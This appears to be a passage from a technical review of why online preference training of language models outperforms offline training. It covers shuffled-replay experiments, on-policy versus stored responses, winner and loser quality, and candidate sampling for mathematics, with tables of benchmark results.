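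When the starting model solves none of the problems, the policy gradient from a pass-or-fail reward is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems near the edge of the model's ability. This can extend what the model can do, but the new information comes from the teacher, not from exploration. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, a learner rewarded only for final outcomes may need a number of reward queries that grows exponentially with response length.

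Training on preference pairs could give different results, because an annotator can say which of two failed attempts came closer, while a pass-or-fail check gives both zero. Such comparisons might guide a model much as partial credit did on the AIME problem, but none of these experiments tested that. Comparisons would not help in Xie and colleagues' example, where nearly every pair contains the same response twice.

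## What experiments show about why online training does better

Online training usually beats offline training on the same prompts. A capable starting model makes online training possible but doesn't explain this advantage. The new responses generated during training might cover the range of useful responses better, or they might just be better written. The online arm may also get more labels, a stronger annotator or more computing time, and few comparisons hold all of these fixed.

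### The same labels and the same distance from the start

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, is an early and careful comparison of the two approaches. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human raters and relabelled four public datasets: summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue, and side-by-side comparisons from Chat Arena. The offline arm trained a 770-million-parameter policy on these labels with the IPO loss. The online arm used the same labels to train a proxy preference model of the same size, which then judged pairs of responses sampled from the policy. Both arms therefore relied on the same labels from the golden model.

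The experiments compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to exploit errors in its training signal. For both kinds of policy, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The online policy generally did better at a given divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The gap was widest for summaries and helpful dialogue. Poor tuning of the offline policy probably doesn't explain the gap, since the offline runs varied the learning rate, β and training length, while the online runs used a single setting.

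### Replaying the online data out of order

If online training does better because it sees a wider range of responses, an offline learner should do as well when given those responses. Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's label. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, since each update uses the same data. They then shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them.

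This policy saw the same prompts, responses and labels as the online policy, but on most of the datasets it did little better than ordinary offline training. Only on Chat Arena did it come close to the online result. Coverage alone therefore leaves much of the gap unexplained, at least for these small models and the IPO loss. A better annotator can't explain the gap either, because the same proxy labelled the pairs in both runs.

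The theory of improving coverage doesn't predict this result. The order of the pairs doesn't change the exact minimum of a loss over a fixed set, and the shuffled set still contains the informative pairs from late in the run. The gap could come from how gradient descent uses the data. It could also come partly from IPO, whose optimum depends on which policy supplied the responses. Tang and colleagues expect DPO to behave similarly, but they didn't run the replay with it.

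Shuffling the data lowered performance only when the shuffling was extensive. This suggests that somewhat out-of-date responses can still be useful, as iterative methods require.

The researchers also tested the effect of response quality by sampling both responses in each pair from a fully trained online policy, which had a high win rate, and having the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs barely improved on the starting model. Pairing responses from an early online policy with responses from the fully trained one did not help much either. Results were better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model. This may be because comparing two excellent answers gives no information about how either compares with the mediocre answers that the starting model writes.

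### Better at ranking, worse at writing

These experiments also showed that policies that rank pairs more accurately don't necessarily write better responses. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the stored pairs correctly, while online policies ranked slightly under half correctly but still wrote better responses. Among the offline runs, ranking accuracy correlated little with win rate.

Even the online policies did no better than chance at ranking pairs of their own responses. Tang and colleagues conclude that all their policies were probably far from optimal, whereas convergence theorems for the online loop assume that each round nearly minimises its loss.

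The proxy preference model ranked pairs more accurately than either kind of policy, but its accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the proxy's training data. This drop is one reason the online win rate eventually declined.

### When the order stops mattering

Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simpler loss, Best-of-2, which raises the probability of the preferred response without using the rejected one. Online training still did better on two of the three datasets, but this time the shuffled replay closely matched it. With this loss, coverage can account for most of the gap.

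A short calculation suggests why the loser matters. For responses sampled from the current policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Half the responses in a batch of pairs are winners and half are losers, so their average gradients cancel if the policy being trained generated them. Pushing down losers then has the same average effect as pushing up winners, as long as every pair has the same weight, as it does at the start of DPO or IPO training. When the responses come from another policy, the gradients no longer cancel, and pushing down losers can move probability to responses outside the data. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the stored winners lost probability under every method, most of all in offline training. Best-of-2 never pushes a response down, which would explain why the order of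 its data matters less.

As policies grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled replay also came much closer to online training on two of three datasets, while results on the third, Chat Arena, were unclear. Ordinary offline training narrowed the gap too, but more slowly. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap for models of the size developers now use than it did in the main experiment.

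### New batches compared with repeated passes

In January 2026, Kim and colleagues tested their coverage theory on summarisation with a small Pythia model. In each of the online arm's five rounds, the model wrote two summaries of every post and a reward model picked the better one. The offline arm made five passes over the pairs from the first round. Those pairs came from the starting model, so the offline arm began with no distribution shift.

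The online arm had a clearly higher win rate and reward, averaged over five runs. The offline arm stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. This fits the theory, but the online arm also trained on five times as many distinct labelled pairs. Repeating one batch five times can cause overfitting, even if new responses from the starting model would have worked as well as the online arm's responses. A third arm that drew a new batch from the starting model in every round would have separated the two explanations.

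Their second experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, prompts from UltraFeedback and another reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent:

| Training | DPO | Preference distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Offline, three passes | 41.3 | 36.5 |
| Online, round 1 | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Online, round 2 | 43.2 | 41.4 |
| Online, round 3 | 45.4 | 44.0 |

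Preference distillation replaces each win-or-loss label with the win probability implied by the reward model. Online training gained about 7.5 points with this method, compared with 4.2 with DPO. This is some evidence that online training's advantage doesn't depend on noisy labels, although the table doesn't report variation between runs.

Three offline passes of DPO still did better than one online round, so most of the improvement over the starting model did not require new responses. The two DPO models scored about the same on other benchmarks. The online model was ahead on school mathematics (77.3% to 76.5%), and the offline model was ahead on TruthfulQA (57.2% to 55.5%).

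Kim and colleagues also ran REBEL, a method that fits reward differences and uses each round's policy as the reference for the next. Its win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts the rewards already learned reached 44.1% in the fifth round and was still improving. The differences are small, but their direction is what one would expect if a moving reference gradually removes the KL penalty.

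### Models whose own responses are poor training data

Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through RLHF at Meta. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared it with four models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They trained each for two rounds, either on UltraFeedback's stored responses or on pairs the model had just written. The same small preference model, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pair. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

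| Round 1 → round 2 | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Stored | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Stored → stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Stored → own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own → stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own → own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

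Llama did better from the start when trained on its own responses. Zephyr gained more than twice as much from stored responses in the first round, but then gained four times as much from its own. The three weakest models did better with stored responses throughout, though often by less than two points. At a win rate of 5%, the choice of 805 test prompts alone can produce a standard error of about 0.8 points.

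Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the first, preference injection, a model learns what annotators like and benefits from diverse pairs. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it refines responses that are already good and benefits from high-quality pairs. To separate the effects of diversity and quality from that of on-policy sampling, they also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo preferred these responses to UltraFeedback's winners in about 59% of comparisons, but the two responses in each pair were more alike.

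In the first round, the Llama pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about the same as its own responses and much less than the 12.7 points from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 12.5 for Zephyr's own responses and 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback. So more than half of the second-round advantage of Zephyr's own responses over UltraFeedback did not require on-policy sampling, since another model's responses also provided it. Without length control, the Llama pairs and Zephyr's own responses both led to win rates of about 37%.

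The weak first-round result resembles what Tang and colleagues found when both responses came from a strong policy. Zephyr's answers were short at first, averaging 824 characters. Training on UltraFeedback raised the average to 1,903, while training on its own responses raised it to 1,278. When a model rarely writes a full answer, the annotator rarely gets to prefer one. Pairs of full answers from Llama don't compare Zephyr's current answers with better ones either. On this reading, the problem in the first stage is the starting model's coverage, and "diversity" means including comparisons between the answers the model writes now and better ones. The paper measures diversity by the difference in log-probability between the responses in a pair, which is only a rough guide to how their content differs.

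Sun and colleagues choose training data by having PairRM compare a model's responses with the stored ones on 2,000 prompts. They train the model on its own responses if those win more than half of the comparisons, and on the stored ones otherwise. (The paper's printed formula gives the stored responses' share of wins, but its scores and conclusions fit the model's share.) Initially, Llama won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr 40% and the others 22–35%. With DPO, this rule picked the better source at 14 of 15 starting points. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when it won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from stored data. The test takes about 3% of the computing time of one training pass. It measures relative quality and not diversity, so its success is not direct evidence for the two-stage account.

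The rule also failed badly once with another loss, SLiC. Llama won 66% of comparisons after training on stored responses, but a round of training on its own responses cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the loss caused this drop, since there was no such collapse with DPO.

### Which response in the pair matters

UltraFeedback may also have worked because of its winners. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested this with an eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and varied one side of the pair at a time. These are the length-controlled win rates after training on UltraFeedback prompts, starting from 12.7%:

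| Response that varied | Best winner, varied loser | Varied winner, worst loser |
|---|---|---|
| Second best | 33.6 | 30.9 |
| Middle | 34.2 | 26.7 |
| Second worst | 34.5 | 25.8 |

Using the best response as the winner and the worst as the loser gave a score of 36.5%. Replacing the winner with the second-worst response lowered the score by 10.7 points, while replacing the loser with the second-best response lowered it by 2.9. When Pan and colleagues kept the winners the same and changed only the quality gap between winner and loser, the larger gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

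Their theory gives less support to this asymmetry than the experiment does. If winners and losers come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the formula, doubling a response's probability among winners has the same effect as halving it among losers. Pan and colleagues argue, however, that changes to the losers often affect only responses that are rare among the winners. Real pairs also violate the independence assumption, because whether a response is labelled a winner or a loser depends on the response it is compared with.

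They then kept the best winners and sampled every loser from the current policy. By the calculation above, the average gradient from such losers is close to zero while the weights are nearly equal, so DPO behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a KL penalty. The win rate was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain fine-tuning and 36.5% for offline DPO on the best and worst responses. The method was worse than offline DPO at following precise instructions, at 74.5% compared with 77.4%. Sampling only the losers from the current policy therefore adds little. Much of the value of online data must come from finding good responses, or from comparing two of the model's own responses.

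### Mixing old and new responses

Developers can mix the two sources, as Pan and colleagues did by adding a small share of on-policy responses to offline data. When the preferred responses in the offline data were good, a 10% share raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4%, and a 20% share raised it to 39.2%. When they were poor, a 10% share raised it only from 25.8% to 27.7%. On-policy responses therefore helped more when the preferred offline responses were good, although TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points in the stronger mixture.

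Pan and colleagues describe shares of 10–20% on-policy data as common in the literature. Citing the report on Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they warn that relying too heavily on such data can make training unstable. But in Sun and colleagues' experiments, Llama did best after two rounds of training entirely on its own responses. The right share probably depends on the starting model, and Pan and colleagues tested only one.

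According to Sun and colleagues, some developers train on the model's own responses from the beginning, while others start with stored pairs. They cite Alibaba's open model Qwen3, which learned first from other models' responses and then from its own, though by imitation rather than from preference pairs. Zephyr's results support this order for a weak starting model, while Llama's suggest that a stronger one can skip the first step.

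### Trying more candidates

If online training works because it finds better winners, sampling more responses to each prompt should help. In mathematics, developers often sample N solutions, use an automatic check of the final answer to choose a correct one as the winner, and take an incorrect one as the loser. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, compared different values of N over four rounds of DPO. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

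| Solutions per problem | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| 4 | 21.1 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| 8 | 20.6 | 57.3 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 56.9 |
| PACE (2 or 3) | 22.2 | 57.5 | 57.6 |

Sampling sixteen solutions instead of two took five to six times as long per problem. It raised Qwen3-4B's score by about one point and lowered Llama's by one. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B improved steadily from 33.7% to 36.3% when it answered without a long chain of reasoning. The benefit of more sampling therefore depends on the model, but in the main experiments it was poor for the extra time.

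Part of the reason is that a correct final answer can follow from faulty reasoning. Suppose a solution is sound with probability α, and an unsound one still passes the check with probability ε. The share of passing solutions that are unsound is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 5%, this is about 5% for a problem the model solves half the time and 49% for one it solves one time in twenty. A larger N brings more of these hard problems into the training data. Human reviewers judged 28% of accepted solutions to be false positives when two attempts were enough to get both a pass and a fail, and 49% when it took five to eight. Two AI judges found the same upward trend but only between a quarter and just over half as many errors, so an AI judge can badly underestimate the false-positive rate.

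It is less clear that false positives caused Llama's lower scores. When Rao and colleagues trained on 5,000 pairs for each number of sampled solutions (N), the score was always 21.3% or 21.4%. Their text describes a decline at N = 16, but their table shows none. In the main experiment, N = 16 also produced about three times as many training pairs as N = 2, so the model received more updates. A test with corrupted labels gave mixed evidence. After the researchers replaced 20% of the correct answers with zero, sampling sixteen solutions produced a match for the false answer in 28% of cases, compared with 4% for two. But after four rounds, the model trained with sixteen solutions scored higher than the one trained with two, at 19.1% compared with 12.7%.

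The alternative, PACE, samples two solutions. If both are wrong, it gives the model one of them with the correct answer and prompts it for a correction. It then removes the final answer from the correction and checks that the model can derive that answer again from the remaining reasoning. A correction that passes becomes the winner, and the original mistake becomes the loser. On Llama, PACE scored half a point higher than ordinary training with two solutions, about the same as the variation between runs. Leaving the failed attempt out of the correction prompt lowered the score to 18.0%. PACE can reach solutions that the model wouldn't find in a few attempts, but it needs the correct answer, which isn't available for open-ended requests.

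In the first round, N = 16 was ahead of PACE, at 21.5% to 19.8%. By the fourth round, it had fallen to 20.7% while PACE had risen to 22.2%.

### Other differences between the arms

The main comparisons control for different things:

| Comparison | Annotator | Judge | Data in the offline arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, shuffled replay | Same proxy model in both arms | Golden model | Same pairs as the online arm |
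| Kim and colleagues, summaries | Same reward model in both arms | GPT-5 mini | One-fifth as many distinct pairs |
| Kim and colleagues, chat | Same reward model in both arms | GPT-4 Turbo | Three passes, against three new batches |
| Sun and colleagues, first round | PairRM in both arms | GPT-4 Turbo | Same prompts, one pass |

Different annotators could explain part of the gain in Guo and colleagues' early comparison, but the comparisons in the table avoid this problem. Using the same model as annotator and judge doesn't fully explain the gain either, because online training also did better in several experiments that used different models. Those models may still share preferences, such as for a certain style or format, and none of the four comparisons used human raters to judge the results. Tang and colleagues used the golden model both to supply the original labels and to judge the results,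 and they tested the policies on prompts from the training data.

Response length affects win rates, but controlling for it doesn't remove the online advantage. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, Llama's answers were 29% longer after two rounds of training on its own responses. Its win rate was 50.6% without length control and 44.5% with it, still far above the 27.8% from two rounds on stored data. In Kim and colleagues' chat experiment, online training led offline DPO by 2.4 points without length control and 4.2 points with it.

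Unequal budgets are harder to dismiss as an explanation for the online advantage. Tang and colleagues matched KL divergence, but this doesn't equalise computing time, and their online arm also had to train a proxy and generate responses. An offline developer with the same budget could buy more labels, use a larger model or try more settings. Some of the reported advantage may therefore come from the larger budget.

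### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is that online data are close to the current policy. The shuffled replay kept the responses and labels fixed and still lost most of the online gain. Liu and colleagues closed the gap by changing the loss on stored data, which also suggests that how training uses responses matters, as well as which responses it has. But closeness helps only if the model already writes some answers worth reinforcing. Zephyr's first round is the clearest counterexample to a general rule that on-policy data are best.

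Coverage remains a good explanation for online training's advantage when the starting model is weak, and for larger policies in Tang and colleagues' tests. The quality of the preferred responses also matters, regardless of their source. Neither higher ranking accuracy nor a wider quality gap within each pair explains the advantage. How much the extra labels contribute is still unknown. Measuring this would require a version of Kim and colleagues' experiment where both arms receive the same number of new labels in every round and one arm always samples from the starting model.
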